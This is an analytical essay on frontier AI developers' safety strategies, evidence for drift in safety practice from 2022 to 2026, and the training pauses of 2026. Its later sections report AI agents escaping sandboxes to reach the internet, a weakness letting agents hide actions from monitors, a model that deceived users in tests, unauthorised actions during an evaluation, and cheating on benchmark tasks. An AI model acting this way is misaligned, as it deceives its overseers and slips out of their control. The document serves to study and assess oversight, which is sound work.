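There is fairly good evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices when these require little sacrifice, but poor evidence that they copy promises to hold a model back. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei adds in a footnote that a company can influence competitors this way without being the leader, though less powerfully. A careful company could therefore give up part of its lead and keep much of its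 influence. Anthropic's experience supports this. It held back its Mythos models for about four months in 2026, and in September Alberto still counted it as one of two companies dominating the frontier in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Nobody has measured whether the benefit of a careful company's example outweighs the risk it adds by speeding up the field. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent without the company, and its example lowers this to 16 per cent. If each month of acceleration adds one percentage point, because everyone has less time to prepare, the company makes the world safer only if it speeds up the field by less than four months. An analyst could estimate the real figures by comparing rivals' spending and release dates before and after the company's releases, and noting which safeguards the rivals adopted.

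The usual reply is that the race would continue anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Amodei says this without qualification. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If Anthropic's example strongly affects how its rivals treat safety, it probably affects how fast they move as well.

### Holding a lead to spend later

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a different reason for careful companies to stay ahead. He would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the careful companies to pause together just before superintelligence, for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, using the most advanced AI they had. He therefore opposes what he calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", because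 a careful company that stops now will have no lead left for that later pause.

This plan needs companies that have a long lead and are willing to give it up at the right moment. Individual developers have typically led for only weeks. Two careful companies acting together could have a longer lead, but CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month. Alexander has put the chance of success at over 90 per cent if the plan is executed very well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander derived his figure from his own estimate of the overall risk, so it reflects his optimism more than it supports the plan.

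Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) works out how much time Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain. If six more generations lead to an AI that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Over six generations that would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei believes could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own standard, the wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is far too short, and most of the benefit depends on a law.

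In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz rejects the excuse that somebody else would build the technology anyway, but agrees with Alexander that people should work for a global pause while preparing in case it fails. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the race, is unsure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others. He argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Outsiders can check whether a company is meeting this duty by looking at how hard it works for a joint slowdown.

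Delaying AI would also harm people who need its benefits sooner. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If AI's benefits would last 50 years, a one-year delay loses 2% of them. By this calculation, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing all the benefits by more than two percentage points, though they would still come too late for the people who die during that year.

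### Keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei predicts that AI will become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that authoritarian governments could use AI to make repression permanent. He concludes that democracies must lead.

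This is a reason for speed only if an authoritarian rival is close behind and the lead depends mainly on how fast American companies move. Evidence on how close China is is mixed. According to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Anthropic found in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first had models of that class in February, which suggests a gap of about eight months in this one skill. Alberto judged in September that China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

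Amodei attributes the lead in large part to American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which weakens the case for speed. Governments could tighten those controls while companies slowed down, as his September essay proposes.

The argument also concerns the lead of democracies as a group. If OpenAI moves two months ahead of Anthropic, the distance between the United States and China may not change. Fear of China therefore gives Anthropic little reason to race OpenAI, and it is compatible with both companies slowing down together. It is even a reason to delay when security is poor, because China may steal a powerful model if a company trains it before it can protect it.

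Critics object that racing gives the other side a reason to race. The reactions to Amodei's September essay partly support this. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China called it a "Cold War playbook". People who favour speed reply that China would never keep to an agreement. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz lists this among the most common objections to a coordinated slowdown, along with the objection that America would never agree either. The two governments have since set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which shows that they can agree on something, but the channel doesn't limit either country's pace.

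### Releasing early so that society can adapt

OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual series of releases gives people, governments and institutions time to understand AI and adjust to it, whereas a single powerful system arriving without warning would not. The argument holds if each release causes only harm that society can recover from, and if people use the time before the next one.

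The best case for early access in 2026 came from Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners for cyberdefence. By Amodei's account, many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available. Mythos also helped convince policymakers that the risks were real, and neither benefit required a general release.

The interval between releases also affects how well institutions can adapt. If they take 12 months to adjust to a new model and a new one arrives every three months, they are dealing with four at once. With six months between models, they deal with two. Amodei worried in June that governments' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology. The argument for gradual adaptation therefore supports building new models less often as much as it supports showing them to people early.

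One objection to holding models back is that a company could develop a far stronger model in private and surprise everyone later. Outside evaluators and published test results can reduce that risk without giving attackers access to the model. Early release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose from a private test.

### Using computing power before it accumulates

The same OpenAI essay gave another reason to develop AGI soon, the overhang argument. If developers pause while chip factories keep working, computing power accumulates, and the first company to resume can make a sudden jump in capability. If the computing power available for training doubles every six months, a two-year pause ends with 16 times as much. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level in four steps, with time to study each one.

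The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. On the same assumption, available computing power would grow by only about 41 per cent during a 90-day pause. The jump also depends on whether companies keep buying chips, which they do largely because of the race. If the doubling time lengthened to two years during a pause, a two-year pause would only double the supply.

OpenAI's conduct did not fit the overhang argument well. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production, which would make any later overhang larger. A company worried mainly about overhang would have tried to slow the growth in chips.

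Events have also weakened the main premise of the overhang argument. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, carrying on at full speed could itself produce a sudden jump. After a long pause, governments could still prevent a jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages. But they would need to monitor large data centres, and a secret project could ignore the limit, so the argument still has some force against a long pause that nobody can enforce.

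### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

A company can use even a sound argument as an excuse for what it wanted to do anyway. Four questions help show whether it is doing so.

| Question | Points to a reason | Points to a rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the argument ever favour slowing down? | Some realistic finding would favour it | A company that is behind, level or ahead should always go faster |
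| Did the company state the condition beforehand? | It wrote down a measurable condition that others can check | The condition appears, or changes, when it would start to bind |
| Who bears the risk? | People exposed to the risk can inspect and block the decision | The company takes the gains, and others have no say |
| Did the company act on the argument when that cost money? | It gave up revenue or part of its lead | It acted only when doing so was free or unavoidable |

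Anthropic is a useful case because its critics and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly about its record. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine things that he thought contradicted the company's claims, and Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by Mowshowitz, sets out both lists.

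Amodei's two *Pace the Frontier* essays favour slowing down, at least for the industry as a whole. But Calvin also quoted Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, it would justify speed in every situation, and it contradicts Amodei's own footnote. Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled this and two other items on the list better.

Anthropic does worst on stating conditions in advance. Its old pledge to pause included such a condition, but the company dropped it. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't specify what finding would trigger this. OpenAI was more definite in its charter, where it promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success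 within two years as a typical trigger, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, asks Anthropic's staff to record in advance what evidence would make them leave, and a board could do the same for its own decisions.

Anthropic and its employees have gained from building AI, but everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the company raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and that nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires. Amodei has called for governments to have the power to block a model, which counts in the company's favour because that power would give the public a say. Calvin objects that a bill Anthropic drafted for Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for using it.

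Anthropic does best when judged by what it has given up for safety. Amodei estimates that holding back Mythos "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company also refuses to sell to firms under Chinese control, and its filters against biological weapons are so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against it. Mowshowitz agrees that such decisions involved large sacrifices, although he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Outsiders cannot always check how much the company gave up. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of a training run that the company says it postponed.

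These sacrifices are hard to explain if the race to the top is only an excuse. But they do not show that Anthropic would give up its position at the frontier, as Alexander's plan eventually requires. A company that intends to use its lead for safety could write down now how much of the lead it will use, what work it will do, and which outsiders will judge when the time has come.

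## Judging whether safety practice drifted between 2022 and 2026

Drift is much easier to see after an accident than before one. Investigators already know which shortcut mattered, so they trace the small decisions that led to it and overlook the ones that led nowhere. The theory is also hard to disprove, because an accident is taken as proof that a company drifted, while a clean record could mean that it is drifting but hasn't had an accident yet. Barkett and colleagues, who think AI developers are prone to drift, admit that the framework's "full evidentiary record only ever exists after the failure it predicts".

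This is a serious objection to telling an organisation's history as a story of drift, but a weaker objection to measuring drift. Evidence could disprove the claim that OpenAI cut its testing for commercial reasons, as long as someone first decides what counts as testing, which years to compare and what result would refute the claim.

### A test that drift could fail

1. Choose the indicator before looking at its history. Somebody who searches through twenty measures, each with a one in ten chance of worsening for unrelated reasons, should expect to find two that worsened.
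2. Define it in the same way for every year.
3. Set a baseline, preferably from several releases, since a single one may have been unusual.
4. Allow for rising capability. If the tasks an agent can do grow from ten minutes to ten hours, a company that spends ten times as long on testing can complete only a sixth as many runs.
5. Look for a link to pressure, such as a test that managers shortened to meet a date.
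6. Write down what would count against drift.

OpenAI's 2024 and 2026 risk ratings measure different things, so a higher rating in 2026 does not by itself show that the company relaxed its standards. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation. That score described the risk left once safeguards were in place. Two years later OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, which it treats as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. This rating describes what the models can do, and OpenAI must then add safeguards to match.

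The fifth step is to separate drift from other explanations for the same change. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that safety researchers would resign and complain in public if their company were drifting, and a 40 per cent chance if it were not. Such resignations should raise a 50 per cent estimate of drift to 60 per cent. A memo cancelling a test to save a launch date might have a 60 per cent chance of appearing under drift and a 5 per cent chance otherwise, so it would raise the same 50 per cent estimate to 92 per cent.

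| Indicator | Definition for every year | Baseline | What would count against drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for testing | Time from testers' first access to a near-final model until its release | GPT-4, 2022 to 2023 | Time holds steady or grows, or shorter tests find as much |
| System cards | Delay between release and a document with results of tests for dangerous abilities | GPT-4, March 2023 | Cards arrive on time with no less detail |
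| Independent grades | Grade under one unchanged rubric | First index, 2024 | Grades rise |
| Outside access | What outsiders may examine, and for how long | GPT-4, 2022 to 2023 | Access widens |
| Safeguards in use | Protections running on products and on internal work | GPT-4, March 2023 | Protections strengthen and none lapses |

Anyone who writes such a table in late 2026 already knows part of the record. The definitions limit how much hindsight can shape the answer, but only future releases can provide a fully fair test.

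### Time for testing before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting outside experts that August, and more than 50 took part. They tried to draw out harmful behaviour while OpenAI adjusted the model in response.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had drastically cut the time it gave to safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers had up to six months with GPT-4 but expected less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing.

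| Model | Release | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About seven months after training ended; up to six for testers |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | One week for METR, with an earlier version |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers, by press accounts |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks for METR |
| GPT-5.6 | June and July 2026 | Limited preview before general release |

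The contrast between months and days probably exaggerates the fall in testing time, because the GPT-4 figure includes the time OpenAI spent changing the model. In the launch post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI describes spending six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4. The company ran its internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, days before release, although it had tested similar versions earlier. Counting only the days testers had the finished model might therefore give a short time for GPT-4 too.

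The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is cleaner, because the same outside group, METR, tested both for OpenAI. METR's testing time rose from one week to four within six months. That is still much less than GPT-4's testers had, but the increase counts against a steady decline. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 had its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but this description covers the amount of testing as well as its length, and it comes from the company selling the model.

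Of the five indicators, this one has the most direct link to pressure. A person involved in testing o3 told the newspaper that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Another source complained that in 2024 OpenAI had sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests. Both accounts are anonymous and come from people unhappy with the company, but they are specific and describe commercial demand shortening safety testing.

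OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some tests, which could well be true. Fifty people testing for ten days put in as many hours as five people testing for a hundred, and software can do the work of even more people. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and adding testers does little to speed those up. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by running its 2025 tests on the early version of GPT-4. If the tests found within days what people had taken two months to find, the shorter period would have done little to weaken the testing.

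Outside pressure can also push developers towards caution. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the request of the US government, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The delay before general release is therefore weak evidence of how long the company would have waited on its own.

### When system cards appeared and what they contained

OpenAI published GPT-4's system card when it released the model. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the system card until 8 August, almost three months later. The record was worst in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card, a document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card the following month.

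Three companies lapsed within about four months. A ratchet would produce this pattern, but so would separate reasons for haste at each company, and nothing published shows that one company cited another's missing card. The examples are also well known because they are failures, so they don't show how common lapses were. A proper count would include every release by every developer, on time or not. It would also need a rule for models such as GPT-4.1, because a company that can decide a model is not at the frontier can improve its record by reclassifying its releases.

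The lapse did not become standard practice at OpenAI, which published the preview card for GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, the day the limited preview began and before most customers could use the model. California now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so publishing a card on time in 2026 is weaker evidence of voluntary care than it would have been in 2023.

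The content of system cards changed separately from their timing. GPT-4's card left out the risks of its image features and of customers training the model further. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety, so there was already commercial pressure in the baseline year. The GPT-4o card, though late, added ratings against the company's safety framework, which had not existed when GPT-4 came out. The GPT-5.6 card goes further and describes safeguards fitted to three models of different ability. Comparing only the timing of the cards would miss this growth in disclosure, but timing still matters because a risk assessment is most useful before people start using the model.

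### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers. In the first edition, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies received a D+ or lower, according to a magazine account quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In July 2026, Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so all three had improved since the first edition.

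xAI went the other way. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records its fall from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade. The index had added the French developer Mistral since the previous edition, but Mistral came last, so its arrival cannot explain why xAI dropped.

These grades are a poor way to compare years because the method kept changing. The index covered six companies in 2024, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. Experts judge partly from a questionnaire, and Cumming (2025), writing for the institute, reports that five leading companies answered it for the first time in the December edition. A company's grade could therefore rise because it described practices it already followed. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists xAI among four companies that did not respond in 2026, and this may partly explain why xAI's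 grade fell.

Graders may also become stricter as models become more powerful. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators, and reserves the top grade for companies whose effort is "clearly commensurate with the stakes". Under such a rule, a framework that never changed could fall from a B to a C as the stakes rose. The grade would then track something close to Rasmussen's safety margin, and a company with a steady C would be keeping pace with the stakes. If graders instead reward the number of protections, a steady C means the company has made no progress, so readers can't interpret the grade without knowing which standard was used.

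Alaga and colleagues warn that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively. Researchers could get round this by giving the same graders documents from 2023, 2025 and 2026 in random order, with names and dates removed. The graders would give each document two scores, one for the protections it describes and one for how well they suit the model's abilities. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, could do the same. Neither set of ratings could cover 2022, because there were no frameworks to rate then. Alaga and colleagues counted only four in 2024.

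The grades have barely moved for "existential safety", meaning a company's plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. In December 2025 every company got a D or an F (Fortune, 2025), and in July 2026 the reviewers still called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". This is evidence of a persistent gap rather than a growing one. Even good grades would not settle whether safety practice had drifted, because they mix testing with governance and transparency. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

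### Access for outside testers

Outsiders can examine more than they could in 2023, at least at two companies. For GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, make a preliminary assessment of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. For GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier version of the model, some technical background and part of OpenAI's own test results. For GPT-5, METR could also study the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about things METR could not see. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward.

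Access widened again in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and another version without safeguards, read its unedited reasoning, and learned of incidents inside OpenAI. In March, Anthropic had let METR (2026) review an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. For a later review of the risks of automating AI research, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

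METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve reports produced with developers: one in 2023, three in 2024, six in 2025 and two by late September 2026. The drop in 2026 did not mean less scrutiny, because METR had moved some of its effort into reviewing companies' risk reports and into two broader exercises. All twelve reports concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The list also includes three evaluations of Chinese models, which METR did without the developers' involvement, but none of models from Google, Meta or xAI.

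Wider access has not given outsiders the power to object. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it also relied on an assurance from OpenAI, which it did not verify independently, that no training had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

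The events of that June show that outsiders' judgment of a company's safety depends heavily on where the company lets them look. On 26 June, METR counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal deployments as a reassuring sign. The next day, a security tool flagged the ExploitGym agents, whose written reasoning OpenAI was not monitoring. The danger came from outside the internal deployments, so METR's observation about them may still have been accurate.

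### Safeguards in use

In 2023 OpenAI protected GPT-4 mainly by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering some of its training data, and using classifiers to find customers who broke the rules. OpenAI called these measures limited and "brittle in some cases". In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, and tighter security for the model itself. GPT-5.6 has checks that run while it answers, continuous monitoring, and access that depends on how much OpenAI trusts the user.

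Written commitments also grew from 2022, when no developer had a published safety framework. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that eleven covered the theft of models and nine set out when tests should take place. It would be wrong to call all this an erosion of safety practice, even though several companies have since weakened their promises about pausing.

In one important area, however, developers loosened their restrictions on use. The institute's reviewers noted that four competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. This looks more like a series of business and political decisions than unnoticed drift, because a company cannot seek defence contracts without its executives knowing.

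Internal safeguards are by far the least documented. Without dated descriptions of how developers confined and monitored their agents in 2023 and 2024, outsiders cannot tell whether these safeguards weakened, stayed the same or improved too slowly.

### How practice can improve while the margin shrinks

METR's work is an unusually clear example of safety practice improving while rising capability shrinks the safety margin. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting the model's cheating as success raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes, but METR did not think the difference mattered.

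Seven months later, METR had better access but was much less certain of its results. Counting cheating as success multiplied the estimate for Sol by about 24, compared with 1.4 for the earlier model. METR considered none of its figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its main conclusion relied more on the developer than before.

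METR expects the next problem to be worse. It was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, since OpenAI noticed and reported it. If a later model appears to misbehave much less, it might be better trained, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks no ordinary pre-release test could distinguish these two cases, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Access that would have seemed generous for GPT-4 may therefore be inadequate for a model in 2027.

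Growth in capability can't be used to explain away all evidence against the drift theory. A shrinking safety margin is dangerous whatever its cause, but drift is only the part of the loss that comes from people relaxing their practice under pressure. If protections grew but capability grew faster, looking for a manager who cut corners will not help much.

### The case that AI developers are normalizing deviance

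*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September 2026, is the fullest argument that AI companies are repeating the pattern behind earlier disasters. Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms: structural secrecy, the erosion of independent oversight, production pressure, and false assurance from prior success. Under production pressure, people who want caution have to prove that a release is dangerous, when they should be able to ask others to prove it safe. False assurance means that people treat a run of uneventful releases as evidence that the next will be uneventful too.

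Safety practice can drift without anybody breaking a rule. A company can run every test in its framework, record the results and approve the release, while the standard for approval slips a little each time. Safety staff who look only for violations would miss the drift.

The evidence is much weaker than the account of how drift works. All three historical cases ended in disaster. Suppose that out of a hundred organisations, ninety show the four mechanisms and three have a disaster. All three disasters could happen among the ninety, and a study of those three organisations would find the mechanisms every time, although 87 others had the same mechanisms and no disaster. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found similar behaviour in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If the mechanisms are that common, finding them at an AI company is little help in predicting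 whether it will fail.

Barkett and colleagues don't measure change over time in AI itself, such as by comparing testing periods, system cards or access across releases, and they acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Of the mechanisms they discuss, production pressure is supported by the accounts of o3's testing described above. Erosion has less support, because outside access has widened at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023, though it is still at the developers' discretion. The paper also cites the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the danger from false assurance is no longer hypothetical. The attack shows that containment failed, but connecting it with false assurance would require evidence that OpenAI had accepted weaker containment because earlier tests had gone well.

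Experience can sometimes justify confidence. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max low risk partly because earlier systems had caused little trouble of the relevant kind. But it also calculated a worst case for the following six months, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and said what kind of breakthrough would invalidate its reasoning. A judgement with a stated capability limit and end date is much harder to normalize than a general feeling that the last release went fine.

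Barkett and colleagues propose a better test than the one they carry out. Researchers would collect every revision of the companies' frameworks, record whether each made the rules stricter or looser, and compare the revision dates with those of competitive events and safety incidents. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but should follow competitive events and loosen the rules if companies are normalizing deviance.

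Competitive events happen so often that a rule change could easily follow one by chance. If a new leader appeared exactly every seven weeks, a date chosen at random would fall within four weeks after a change of lead more than half the time. Researchers would have to show that looser rules follow rivals' releases more often than chance would predict, and more often than stricter rules do. They would also be studying companies' promises, which may change without any change in practice.

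A rough trial of the test gives mixed results. The clauses in which OpenAI and Anthropic tie their commitments to competitors' behaviour suggest normalization, while OpenAI's stricter controls after the July attack suggest learning. There are too few such cases to say which process is stronger.

### Other explanations for the record

Whether safety practice seems to have drifted depends heavily on the choice of GPT-4 as a baseline. OpenAI released ChatGPT without a system card in November 2022, in the middle of GPT-4's long testing period. Disclosure improved greatly between that release and 2023, but worsened between GPT-4's release and 2025. GPT-4 may have received exceptional care because it was a large step and no rival was close. In that case, the later, shorter tests would be a return to ordinary practice rather than drift from an established norm, though ordinary practice could still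 be inadequate.

Barkett and colleagues recognize that AI has no mature standard, and they argue that industry practice becomes the standard by default. They are probably right about the danger, but the lack of a mature standard makes their thesis harder to test, because deviance can't become normal without an earlier norm to deviate from.

Deliberate choice explains some of the clearest changes better than drift does. OpenAI gave a reason for omitting GPT-4.1's system card, and companies negotiated their military contracts openly enough for reviewers to follow. These decisions may be unwise, and competition may have forced them, as the race models predict, but they differ from the slow, unnoticed loss of safety margin that Rasmussen described.

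Learning and better tools explain the improvements after early 2025 fairly well. METR gained time and access as it and OpenAI worked out what a useful evaluation required, and automated tests let people check more in less time. Embarrassment may also have helped, since practice recovered just after the *Financial Times* report and the complaints about missing cards. If so, it would count as a counter-gradient in Rasmussen's sense, but the timing alone doesn't establish that it helped.

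Together, the five indicators do not show a steady, industry-wide decline from 2022 to 2026. The strongest signs of drift are from 2024 to mid-2025, when OpenAI shortened its testing and several companies published safety information late or not at all. The most worrying gap in the evidence is on containment and monitoring inside companies. The most serious incident of 2026 happened in this area, and there is almost no earlier record to compare it with.

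| Indicator | What changed | Verdict on drift | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for testing | Fell sharply at OpenAI by early 2025, then partly recovered | Likely until April 2025, with some reversal since | Medium that time fell; low that pressure was the main cause |
| System cards | Late or missing at several companies in 2024 and 2025; prompt for GPT-5.6 | A temporary lapse, with no sign that it continued at OpenAI | Medium for OpenAI; low for the industry |
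| Independent grades | Leading companies rose slightly and xAI fell, while the method changed | Undecided | Low |
| Outside access | Much deeper at OpenAI and Anthropic, still by permission | Evidence against drift at these two companies | High for the two; no verdict for others |
| Safeguards in use | Stronger on products; internal record too thin before 2026 | Evidence against drift for protections against misuse; undecided for internal work | Medium for products; low for internal work |

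## What happened when developers held back in 2026

Promises to hold a model back had weakened by early 2026, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work between July and December. This had little precedent. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Lawfare notes that no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

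To judge how far a pause set a company back, an analyst needs to know which work continued as well as which work stopped. A company can halt one kind of training for two weeks and lose no time on its next product if something else would have delayed the product anyway.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then decided job by job what could resume. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited the attack and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability.

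According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. Many research jobs stayed suspended until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted smaller runs to test its safeguards and provide more evidence that its models behaved as intended. According to *Path to Astra*, it lifted the hold on 28 August. The hold lasted at most 39 days, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its condition, because it had not said how much evidence would be enough. It began releasing Astra six days after lifting the hold.

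### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again after a research model got limited internet access on 20 September, this time halting reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It spent part of the pause having teams of agents attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October.

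This is a better record than the one from August because OpenAI described what it had tested and what went wrong. But it concluded only that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it. There could still be routes that take more effort, or that the monitors would detect.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed several other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

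OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, a rival relying on OpenAI's public statements could have thought the pause was still on. If companies are to slow down because others have, they need to know sooner when a pause ends.

OpenAI also held back a finished model. At the end of September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users in internal tests, instead of releasing it in October as planned. On 18 November OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, but published no end date. Work on the series continued, and by 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

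OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to a statement by Greg Brockman reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

### Anthropic's summer pause and its delayed model

At the end of August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some training for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause covered unreleased models and followed two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model tended to keep treating its surroundings as a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from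 its computing clusters and built a system that ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape.

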